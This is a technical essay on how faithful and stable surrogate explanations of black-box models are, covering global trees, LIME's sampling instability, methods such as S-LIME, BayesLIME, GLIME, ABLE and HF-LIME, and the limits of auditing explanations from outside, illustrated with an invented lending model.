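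GLocalX's fidelity was close to that of the trees with many fewer rules, though its rules were often longer than those of the pruned tree. Setzu and colleagues don't report how often a constant label would agree with f, so it's hard to tell how much the rules improve on one, particularly for the credit data, where two rules have a fidelity of 0.786.

A more recent method, *CFIRE* (2025), finds sets of features that local explanations often mark as important together, then builds rules from only those features. The paper tests it on 50 accurate black-box models per task. Testing on many models matters because models with equal accuracy can work differently, so a method that explains one well may fail on another.

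### Why high global fidelity can fail one applicant

The one-question tree for the lender has a fidelity of 98.8%, yet it is wrong about every high earner with a large debt. It refuses all of them, and f approves all of them. They make up only 0.6% of applicants, so they barely affect the average. In general:

disagreement within a group ≤ overall disagreement / group's share of inputs

The tree disagrees with the black box on 1.2% of all applicants, so it can disagree on at most 6% of a group that contains a fifth of them. For a group that contains 0.6% of applicants, the limit is above 100%, so the tree could disagree on every member.

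The tree can also mislead someone whose label it gets right. Our usual applicant earns 28,000 and owes 12,000, and both the tree and f refuse her. She would conclude from the tree that only her debt matters, but f would approve her with the same debt if she earned 45,000. The tree's agreement with f on her application doesn't show whether they would agree if her income changed, and their average agreement is little guide because few people with her debt earn as much as 45,000.

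Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true of a surrogate that matches f on every possible input, but not of one that only has high average fidelity. Exact copies exist for some models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into a single tree with identical outputs. They also proved that checking whether a given tree matches a forest is intractable in general. The conversion requires access to the forest's own trees, and the resulting tree may be too large to read.

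An easier precaution is to report fidelity for each part of the surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, defines fidelity at each end point as the probability that f gives the same label as the tree there. For the lender's tree, that is 100% for people with small debts and 96% for the others. From the lower figure, the applicant can tell that f gives some people in her branch a different answer, but not which people. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends also reporting where local and global surrogates disagree, because a global surrogate may smooth over regions where f follows different patterns.

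### Auditing a model or explaining a decision

A global surrogate is better than local explanations for showing how a model treats people in general. Bastani and colleagues point out that a data scientist using local explanations has to check each prediction separately. They found the diabetes problem by reading one tree, whereas local explanations would have shown it only to someone who happened to compare the right patients. They also use extracted trees in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) to check whether a model depends on prejudiced features.

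Explaining decisions for many people also takes fewer labelled inputs with a global surrogate than with local ones. Trepan needs around 15,000 to choose 15 questions, plus those it uses to decide when to close branches, while LIME uses 5,000 for a single applicant. However, a global method needs realistic data or a good model of it, which an outside auditor may not have. GLocalX, working from LORE's rules, lost at most about three percentage points of fidelity when it had only an estimate of how the features were distributed.

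For a refused applicant, a local surrogate is usually better than a global one because it can use all of its few conditions or features to describe cases like hers. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that their merged rules may explain a single decision less accurately than the original local rule.

Regulators looking for discrimination probably need both. If a feature appears in a global surrogate, they can test it on f directly, but a feature's absence is weak evidence that f doesn't use it. The lender's one-question tree omits income, although a high enough income would change f's decision for 96% of the people the tree refuses.

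## Why repeated LIME runs disagree

LIME fits a new surrogate to a new random sample each time it runs, whereas a lender can fit and check a global surrogate once. Two LIME runs on the same loan application can therefore give different lists of reasons. Explanations can also differ because the input or a setting has changed. Drawing more perturbations reduces only the differences caused by sampling.

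| What changed between the runs | Where the difference can come from |
|---|---|
| Only the sampling seed | Sampling error |
| The input, slightly | Sampling error, or a real difference in how f behaves at the two inputs |
| A setting, such as the kernel width | Sampling error, or a different neighbourhood |

Explanations of nearby inputs may correctly differ. The cubic x³ − 3x, for example, turns at x = 1, and its slope is −0.57 at x = 0.9 and +0.63 at x = 1.1, so the slope of a surrogate with a narrow kernel should change sign between these inputs. A wider kernel can also reverse the sign, even with unlimited samples, as it did for the same cubic at zero. If two runs that differ only in their seed give different explanations, however, at least one of the explanations must contain an error.

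*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports how often LIME selected each feature over 100 runs on each of several inputs. It identifies three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences in how credible the explanations make f look across unrelated, rather than nearby, inputs.

Disagreement between seeds varied a lot from case to case. For one newsgroup message about cryptography, every run gave the same three words. Explanations of a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, also varied little. With artificial data made from a decision tree, different runs could select different features. A user therefore can't tell whether LIME is stable on a given input without repeating the run.

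### How many perturbations count

Disagreement between seeds may seem odd, since f gives the same output whenever it receives the same perturbation. It arises because a simple surrogate can't match f everywhere. Each sample contains different rows, so the best compromise between them differs too. If each feature is missing from half of the rows and all rows count equally, the standard deviation of a weight between runs is roughly:

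2 × (typical gap between f and g) / √(number of perturbations)

The kernel reduces the number of perturbations that count. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is N when N rows have equal weights and 1 when one row has all the weight. The seven rows of the film review "Slow start, brilliant ending" had fairly even weights and an effective sample size of 6.6.

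Now suppose an input has 20 binary features, the software removes each one half the time, and a perturbation with k features removed gets the weight exp(−k/sigma²). Let a = exp(−1/sigma²). Each feature then multiplies the weight by 1 or by a, with equal probability. The average weight is ((1 + a)/2)²⁰ and the average squared weight is ((1 + a²)/2)²⁰, so for 5,000 perturbations:

effective sample size ≈ 5,000 × [(1 + a)² / (2 × (1 + a²))]²⁰

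With a sigma of 1, a is 0.368, the bracket is 0.824, and the result is 104. For tabular data with 20 columns, the default width in Hugging Face's copy of the LIME code is 0.75 × √20, which makes the weight exp(−k/22.5). The last column shows the weighted average number of features missing from a perturbation, assuming unlimited samples.

| Kernel | Effective sample size | Features missing |
|---|---|---|
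| none | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| library default, exp(−k/22.5) | 4,951 | 9.8 |
| sigma = 2 | 3,679 | 8.8 |
| sigma = 1 | 104 | 5.4 |
| sigma = 0.5 | from 1 to about 6 | 0.4 |

For a sigma of 0.5, the formula gives 0.01, which is impossible. The formula fails because the perturbations that should get most of the weight are too rare to appear in the sample. A sample of 5,000 contains on average only 0.1 perturbations with one feature missing and 0.9 with two missing. In most samples, one or two rows therefore get nearly all the weight, and in the rest, about five rows with three features missing share it. That is far too few rows to determine 20 feature weights.

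The default kernel keeps 99% of the sample but hardly localises, because its typical perturbation still lacks almost half the features. In tables with quartile bins, perturbations remove about three quarters of the features, and the default kernel still keeps 99% of the sample.

A smaller sigma makes the explanation more local and less stable. Suppose the typical gap between f and g is 0.2. The standard deviation of a feature's weight between runs is about 0.006 with the default kernel and 0.04 with a sigma of 1. A feature whose weight should be 0.05 would get the wrong sign in roughly one run in ten with a sigma of 1, and almost never with the default. The gap may shrink in a smaller neighbourhood, which would offset some of the instability. Even so, an effective sample size of 1,000 requires about 48,000 perturbations with a sigma of 1, and about 500 million with a sigma of 0.5.

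Users of other packages can easily run into this problem. DEEL, a research project with its own version of LIME, uses 150 perturbations and a kernel width of 45 by default. According to its documentation, the width must suit the size of the input, or all the weights will be close to zero.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure of agreement between two runs is the Jaccard index, which is the number of features selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one. If two runs each select 20 image patches and have 11 in common, the index is 11/29, or 0.38. This is only somewhat above the score of about 0.25 expected from two random selections of 20 out of 50 patches.

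*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices that run from 0 to 100, one for the selected features and one for their weights.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the percentage of features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose two runs select debt and income, and a third selects debt and time in the job. The first two runs share both features, and each shares one of its two features with the third. The VSI is the average of 100, 50 and 50, which is about 67.

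To compute the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI), the software calculates a 95% confidence interval around every weight in each run. It then counts how often the intervals for the same feature overlap between runs and averages the results over the features.

Overlap is a lenient standard for agreement. If one run gives income a weight of 0.20 ± 0.15 and another gives −0.05 ± 0.15, the runs count as agreeing because the intervals overlap, although the signs differ. A small sample makes the estimates less precise and widens the intervals, which can raise the CSI. The CSI is therefore best read alongside the interval widths.

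Visani and colleagues applied the indices to boosted trees trained on loan records from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one reliable borrower's score, using seven features each time. With suitable values for the kernel width and the ridge penalty, the explanations were stable, and the main reasons for the score were his credit bureau score and his lack of missed payments. Poorly chosen values made the explanations inconsistent, which the indices detected. The calculation took ten to twelve seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to skip it before showing someone an explanation.

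### Nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. For an input x, they search a small region around it for the input x' that gives the largest ratio:

(distance between the explanations of x and x') / (distance between x and x')

A ratio of zero means the explanation is constant in that region. No particular value is ideal, so they use the ratio only to compare methods. For tables whose columns are mostly categorical, they compare real records instead of searching for x'.

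Their search allowed 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) and 200 for faster methods. They explained random forests on standard tabular datasets and neural networks on images. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, the network's predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically. Methods that query f on perturbed inputs were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

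These results probably combine sampling error with real changes in f. The paper doesn't mention fixing LIME's seed, and the ratio magnifies sampling error when the inputs are very close. If two runs differ by 0.05 through sampling alone, inputs 0.01 apart get a ratio of 5, and inputs 0.001 apart get a ratio of 50. The search for the worst case also favours pairs with large sampling error. Repeating LIME on the unchanged input would show how much of the difference can come from sampling.

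The shape of f also matters. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on this ratio for C-LIME, the variant that adds normal noise to x. The limit doubles if the steepest slope of f doubles or the standard deviation of the noise halves. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared the stability of LIME's explanations for four kinds of tree-based model. On German credit data, random forests scored 0.791 and LightGBM, a type of boosted trees, scored 0.636, where higher means more stable. On telephone customer data, they scored 0.829 and 0.810. These differences suggest that a stability score depends on the explained model as well as the explanation method.

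Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss whether an explanation should be more stable than f. They conclude that someone debugging f may want to see every influence on its output, including unstable ones, while someone using f to learn about the world needs explanations that leave out the unstable ones. A refused applicant seems to need the first kind of explanation. If f really treats her differently from a nearly identical applicant, an explanation that leaves this out hides something she could object to.

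### S-LIME: when to stop sampling

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one random forest prediction on breast cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations and five features per run. Only three features appeared in every run. Their method, S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME), draws perturbations until another run is unlikely to select different features. It is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.

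Lasso contributes to this instability because it adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of f that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. Two features with similar correlations can easily enter in a different order from one run to the next. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with f = x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.7·x3 and independent features. With 1,000 samples, x3 entered before x2 in about 20% of runs. Ordinary least squares with all three features would recover this f exactly from any adequate sample, so the variation here comes only from the order of selection.

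At each step, S-LIME compares the correlations c1 and c2 of the two leading candidates and accepts the leader if:

c1 − c2 > Z × √(2 × v / n)

Here n is the number of perturbations, v is the estimated variance of the difference for a single perturbation, and Z sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both the current run and a future one. If the lead is too small, the software calculates how many perturbations it would need and starts again. A lead half as large as required requires four times as many perturbations. The test would run forever if two features were equally important, so the user sets a maximum.

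Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs of LIME with 20 runs of S-LIME on single inputs. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the first feature selected and for the first five.

| Black-box model | First: LIME | First: S-LIME | First five: LIME | First five: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
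| Neural network, breast cancer | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The sepsis network predicts a dangerous reaction to infection from 25 measurements, each taken at 24 times. LIME treats these 600 values as separate features. With so many features, some of them nearly tied, 1,000 perturbations are too few for repeated runs to agree.

LIME always had 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 or 100,000, so the comparison doesn't show that S-LIME does better than LIME with the same number of queries. The gain was also smaller on 50 other breast cancer inputs, from 0.80 to 0.84 for five features. S-LIME adds a way to tell when the sample is large enough. It stabilises the feature selection but gives no guarantee about the size of the weights.

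### BayesLIME: an interval for each weight

BayesLIME keeps LIME's fit and adds an interval that shows how uncertain each weight is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the gap between f and g as random error, with a larger variance for perturbations that have a small kernel weight. Bayesian statistics then gives each feature weight a range of plausible values centred on LIME's ordinary ridge estimate. BayLIME is a different method that uses prior knowledge to stabilise the weights.

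In one example, LIME's explanation of a defendant's score with 100 perturbations contradicted its explanation with 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, so a reader could see that the order of the features was still unclear. At 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

The method also estimates how many perturbations a user needs. To know each weight to within ±W with 95% confidence, the total is about:

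4 × (average weighted squared gap) / [(average kernel weight) × (W / 1.96)²]

If the average weighted squared gap is 0.01 and the average kernel weight is 0.5, a W of 0.01 requires about 3,100 perturbations. Halving W requires four times as many. For images of the digit 4, the estimated number of perturbations ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision.

Slack and colleagues tested BayesLIME's 95% intervals on two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images. With 100 perturbations, the intervals contained the "correct" weight between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time. That weight came from a LIME fit with 10,000 perturbations, so the test shows that the intervals predict what LIME would give with a larger sample, but not that this result describes f well. As the sample grows, the intervals shrink towards zero width even if f is strongly curved, so a reader also needs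 the remaining gap between the surrogate and f, which BayesLIME reports separately.

They also report that BayesLIME and a Bayesian version of KernelSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP. They measured stability between nearby inputs, using Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio. BayesLIME returns the same weights as LIME when given the same perturbations, so its intervals can't have produced the gain. The gain probably came from focused sampling, which runs f mainly on perturbations whose outputs the surrogate is least sure about. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling settled after a couple of hundred queries, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

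### GLIME: sampling where the weight is

GLIME draws perturbations directly from the weighted distribution and weights them equally, so the effective sample size is the full sample. For the 20 binary features with a sigma of 1, GLIME would keep each feature with probability 0.73. A thousand such draws give the same effective sample size as about 48,000 ordinary LIME perturbations.

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the combination of small kernel weights and the ridge penalty. Under their formula, with 20 patches and a kernel width (sigma) of 0.25, an image with half its patches removed gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Weights this small let the penalty dominate the fit. In their experiments, removing the kernel made LIME much more stable when the width was small, while removing the penalty helped only a little.

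A comparison of LIME and GLIME on 100 ImageNet photographs ran each method with ten seeds per photograph and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the 20 highest-ranked patches overlapped between runs. With a sigma of 0.25, LIME's index was only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 perturbations, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. GLIME's R² was also consistently higher, and LIME's was near zero at sigmas of 0.25 and 0.5.

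Direct sampling can't add information that a narrow neighbourhood lacks. With 20 features and a sigma of 0.5, about 70% of the draws are exact copies of the input. At 0.25, the formula gives almost only copies, so the surrogate would be perfectly stable but useless. R² can't be calculated on identical rows, so the experiment probably measured distance on another scale. When applying the formula, it is worth checking how often each feature is actually missing.

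Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, in two tests with ten participants each. Where the network was right, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. Where the network was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. These ratings suggest that GLIME's explanations are more convincing, but participants couldn't tell whether the network had used the highlighted patches.

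The S-LIME, BayesLIME and GLIME papers each compare their method mainly with ordinary LIME, using different data and measures. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tests GLIME and OptiLIME on the same tabular datasets, but as competitors to its own surrogate, so it isn't an independent comparison either. For now, S-LIME suits users who need a stable list of features, BayesLIME those who need the uncertainty of each weight, and GLIME those who need a narrow neighbourhood with few queries. Users could also combine the methods, for example by calculating BayesLIME's intervals from GLIME's sample.

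### Stable answers that are wrong

In the example with a sigma of 1, a feature that should have had a weight of 0.05 got the wrong sign in one run in ten. Fixing the seed doesn't change a lender's chance of getting the wrong sign, but every repeat then gives the same result, so repeating the run no longer reveals the error. An explanation that never changed would get perfect stability scores even if it was wrong, with a VSI of 100 and a ratio of zero between nearby inputs.

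DLIME avoids random sampling more sensibly, by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the surrogate to real records near the input, so repeated runs always agree. But Visani and colleagues point out that the fit may be poor where there are few records. An applicant with an unusual history would then get a repeatable explanation based on people who aren't much like her.

Large samples don't prevent this kind of error if the neighbourhood is wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on artificial data in which a decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and a different set of three features determined the label in each. They then used LIME to explain one input per region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions instead of those that mattered locally. More perturbations would only have made it select the same features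 more consistently. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth for one of these inputs, LIME found the three local features.

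## Testing whether a surrogate is faithful

Repeating LIME with new seeds reveals sampling error but not a badly placed neighbourhood. Detecting a poor placement requires comparing the surrogate with f on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The result depends on where those inputs come from, just as the type of perturbation determined which attribution method ranked first in the tests by Han and colleagues.

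### Sampling at the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) that samples centred on the explained input can miss the part of the decision boundary that matters for that input. The invented lender's model f refuses nearly everyone who owes more than 10,000 and earns less than 45,000, including our applicant, who owes 12,000 and earns 28,000. If we sample copies of her with income changed by up to 5,000 and debt by up to 1,000, f refuses them all. The best surrogate for those labels is the constant "refuse", which agrees with f on every copy but doesn't explain why she was refused.

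LIME samples widely enough to reach the boundary, but it can mix different parts of it together. Laugel and colleagues showed this with a random forest as f on the half-moons, a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. LIME's straight boundaries had similar slopes for three points in different places, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. LIME had roughly followed the overall border between the two crescents.

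To measure the problem, they drew test points evenly from a ball around the explained input and calculated the surrogate's AUC against f's labels. AUC is the share of pairs with different labels that the surrogate ranks in the right order, and 0.5 is chance. For the three half-moons points, LIME's AUC was lower in small balls than in large ones, though a local explanation should do better in small balls.

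Their alternative, Local Surrogate, moves the sample to the boundary:

1. Draw points in a small sphere around x and enlarge the sphere until f gives one of them the other label.
2. Take the closest such point as the centre of a new ball.
3. Draw the training sample evenly from that ball and label it with f.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the labels, with equal weights.

They compared it with default LIME and with LIME-K, which is LIME with a smaller kernel width tuned for each dataset. The black boxes were random forests. The other four datasets came from a public repository. The table gives the average AUC over the test inputs.

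| Data | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A smaller kernel width nearly closed the gap on the half-moons data, but not on the real data. The location of the test points is fairly neutral, since they surround the explained input while Local Surrogate trains elsewhere. But AUC can be calculated only if the ball contains both labels, and Laugel and colleagues concede that a radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem. Local Surrogate also learns labels directly, whereas LIME fits probabilities, so the sampling may not account for the whole gain. LIME-K seems imperfectly tuned too, because it did worse than the default on the tennis data.

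Sampling around one boundary point can miss other parts of the boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that several points in different directions may be needed to capture it. Our applicant could cross the boundary by owing 2,000 less or by earning 17,000 more. If we measure distance in money, the debt boundary is closer, and a surrogate fitted in a small enough ball around the nearest boundary point would omit income. If debts have a standard deviation of 3,000 and incomes one of 30,000, and we measure distance in standard deviations, the income boundary is closer (0.57 against 0.67) and the surrogate would omit debt. The choice of units, like the kernel width, therefore affects which part of the boundary the surrogate describes.

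### ABLE: pairs on either side of the boundary

ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) searches for the boundary from many starting points instead of one. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that look for a very small change to an input that alters f's label. The procedure is:

1. Draw 150 neighbours of x by adding normal noise, limited to a distance of 0.2 after scaling the features.
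2. Attack each neighbour until its label changes.
3. Attack the result until the label changes back, which gives a pair of points close to the boundary on opposite sides.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the labels of all 300 points.

They tried four attacks. Three use the gradients of f, so they don't treat f as a black box in the sense used so far. The fourth, HopSkipJump, uses only f's outputs.

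Khadka and colleagues used six tabular datasets (credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, car evaluation and forest cover) and three kinds of neural network, for 18 models. They explained 100 test inputs per dataset and repeated everything with ten seeds. They tested LIME, GLIME, USLIME (which favours samples where f is uncertain) and CALIME (which is designed to preserve causal relations between features). They measured fidelity as R² on f's probabilities, and stability as the Jaccard index of the top five features before and after a slight change to the input.

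| Method | Uses gradients | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD attack | yes | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| ABLE, etDeepFool attack | yes | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| ABLE, FGSM attack | yes | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump attack | no | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| LIME | no | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| GLIME | no | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |
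| USLIME | no | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| CALIME | no | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52 to 65 |

Khadka and colleagues report that ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 models, but that count uses the best of four attacks for each model. With HopSkipJump alone, ABLE beat every baseline on 12. The stability gains are small, and ABLE's average stability with HopSkipJump is slightly below GLIME's. The car data has only six features, so any two sets of five share at least four, and the Jaccard index can't fall below 0.67.

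The setup of the fidelity comparison clearly favours ABLE. ABLE was tested on fresh neighbours within 0.2 of the input, while each baseline was tested on points from its own, often much wider, neighbourhood. An R² of 0.9 close to the input and one of 0.5 over a wide area don't show which surrogate would do better on the same points. ABLE's fidelity also fell as its neighbourhood grew, from 0.908 at a radius of 0.2 to 0.890 at 1.0, averaged over the attacks.

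ABLE's high scores are also somewhat surprising, because its surrogate learns only from labels at the boundary, which carry no information about how fast f's probabilities change further away. An independent test that scored every method on the same points would be more useful than another dataset.

### HF-LIME: a surrogate that bends

A well-placed sample doesn't help much if the surrogate can't follow f. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, keep the sample centred on the input and replace the linear surrogate with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). MARS adds up hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. With income in thousands, a surrogate with one hinge might be:

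g = 0.20 + 0.04 × max(0, income − 33)

An applicant who earns 28,000 could see from the surrogate that a raise of 3,000 would not change her probability of approval, while a raise of 10,000 would lift it to 0.40. A single straight line could not represent both effects.

The method, HF-LIME, works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction from x.
2. Pick a distance in that direction, with probabilities that follow the locality kernel.
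3. Run f on the resulting point, and repeat to build a sample.
4. Fit a MARS surrogate to the outputs with equal weights.
5. Combine the coefficients of all hinges that involve a feature into a score for that feature.

Steps 1 to 3 come from LEMON, a 2023 sampling method unrelated to the method of the same name for mixed kinds of data. LEMON fits a linear surrogate to the same kind of sample as HF-LIME, so comparing LEMON with LIME isolates most of the effect of the sampling, and comparing HF-LIME with LEMON shows the effect of the hinges.

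Shrestha and colleagues used five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients), three black boxes (naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network) and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between f's probabilities and the surrogate's, on 50,000 fresh points per explanation. These are the errors at a kernel width of 1:

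| Data | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| Diabetes | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Breast cancer | 0.265 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.521 | 0.295 | 0.254 |
| Credit | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Liver | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.220 |

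At this width, the hinges cut LEMON's error by 30% to 58% for the forests but by less than 20% for four of the five networks. Averaged over all the settings, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two settings, both with the neural network, although Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME had the lowest error everywhere. One of the two was the breast cancer data at LIME's default width, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

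All three methods used the same test points, an improvement on the ABLE comparison. However, the points followed the distribution that HF-LIME and LEMON train on, while LIME samples from a different one. LIME's error reached 0.985 in one setting. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, so LIME was probably extrapolating far beyond the region where it had enough samples. The comparison with LEMON is therefore more informative than the one with LIME.

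It also tests the whole spline, while the user may see only the feature scores from step 5. A straight line with a slope of 2 consists of two hinges with coefficients +2 and −2, and adding these would give the feature a score of zero. Shrestha and colleagues don't specify how to combine the coefficients or how many hinges their surrogates contained. A user who wants an explanation with the measured fidelity would have to read the full formula.

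### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

HF-LIME gains fidelity by using a more complicated surrogate, but describing a smaller region can also increase fidelity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, which is the size of the region it describes. We can calculate all three for surrogates of the lender's model, which makes an exception for people with over twenty years in the job, using the same population as before.

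| Region | Coverage | Questions in the tree | Agreement with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 (debt) | 98.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 2 (debt, income) | 99.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 3 (debt, income, time in job) | 100% |
| Large debts, up to 20 years in the job | 29% | 1 (income) | 100% |
| Our applicant and near copies | almost 0% | 0 | 100% |

A perfectly faithful surrogate needs three questions to cover everyone, but only one if the region is restricted to people with large debts and ordinary careers. The surrogate in the last row has perfect fidelity and no complexity, but it is the useless constant from the start of this section.

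Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 points from balls of different sizes around an input and fitted a surrogate to each set. For a neural network on the half-moons dataset, the weight of the first feature was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones. For a dataset of concentric circles, decision trees without a size limit became simpler as the ball shrank. On diabetes data, sparse linear surrogates were generally more accurate with fewer features when the ball was smaller.

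They advise users to fit surrogates over a range of radii and check how the accuracy and weights change. They also refitted the half-moons surrogate 500 times at each radius, on fresh samples of 200 points, to separate sampling error from real changes. Using a range of radii is more informative than a single explanation and would have exposed the change of sign, but the user still has to choose the radius. All their regions are also balls, which may not resemble any group of people that a lender or an applicant would recognise.

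### Perturbations that could not occur

A ball around an applicant contains combinations of feature values that no applicant has. High fidelity there may come from inputs that f will never receive in use and that its training data did not cover. Suppose a surrogate agrees with f on 95% of perturbations, but only 10% of the perturbations resemble real people. All the disagreements could fall within that 10%, and the surrogate would then disagree with f on half of the realistic cases.

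Categorical features make this worse. Khadka and colleagues convert them to numbers, for instance by assigning each category an integer, before they add noise and run the attacks. All 22 features of the mushroom data are categorical. If brown is 3 and red is 4, a cap colour of 3.4 doesn't describe any mushroom, but f still returns a probability for it, and ABLE may place its boundary there.

Some samplers are designed to stay close to real data. CALIME learns causal relations from a reference dataset, and AutoLIME makes its changes inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. Both need data that an outsider may lack. In the ABLE experiments, CALIME had the best average fidelity of the four baselines but by far the worst stability.

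Another test uses real records. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild f's predictions from the explanations alone and calculate R² on records held out from the start. For LIME, they multiply each slope by the difference between the person's value and the average. If income has a slope of 0.01 per 1,000, someone who earns 28,000 when the average is 40,000 gets a contribution of −0.12. They average these contributions over people with similar incomes to get a curve for income, then add up the curves for all the features.

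Researchers tested four explanation methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial designs. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, which sets a feature to one value for every data point and averages f's outputs. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. The researchers also deliberately damaged explanations to test which quality measures would detect it. Infidelity, which checks whether f's output changes as the explanation predicts when the input changes, failed to detect shuffled explanations. Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations gave the damaged ones better scores.

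This test uses no artificial inputs in scoring, but the explanations themselves still rely on them. A sum of curves also can't express interactions, so it can score badly even when every local explanation is right about its own input. A refused applicant can learn more from Selbæk and Hammer's score about the method in general than about her own explanation.

### What an outside auditor can check

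In the tests so far, the tester could query f freely and had no reason to cheat. A lender might have a reason to cheat, and a developer can build a model whose surrogate explanations hide a feature the model relies on. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) examined how much outsiders can verify if they see only decisions and the accompanying explanations, as loan applicants might if they pooled their decision letters.

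In this setting, an explanation consists of a region around x and a simple classifier g for that region. The explanation's local loss is the share of real people in the region for whom g and f give different labels. The auditor chooses a tolerable local loss, gamma, and wants to estimate the share of people whose explanations have a local loss above gamma. The auditor receives n randomly chosen people with their decisions and explanations, and can't ask for more.

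The key quantity is lambda, the smallest share of the population in any explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor and nearly any population, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if n is below:

c0 / (e × lambda^(1 − c1 × e))

Here e is the larger of the two errors that the auditor tolerates, one in gamma and one in the final share, and c0 and c1 are constants. For a small e, the required number of decisions grows roughly like 1/lambda. They also give an auditing method that succeeds, up to logarithmic factors, with:

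1/e2² + 1 / (lambda × gamma² × e1²)

where e1 is the tolerated error in gamma and e2 the one in the share. The two results together show that small regions are what makes auditing expensive.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region. If each region holds one person in a thousand, 10,000 decisions would include about ten people from each. If each holds one in a million, the auditor needs ten million decisions to get the same number. An anchor that covers 15% of applicants is comparatively easy to check, since 1,000 decisions would include about 150 people who meet the rule.

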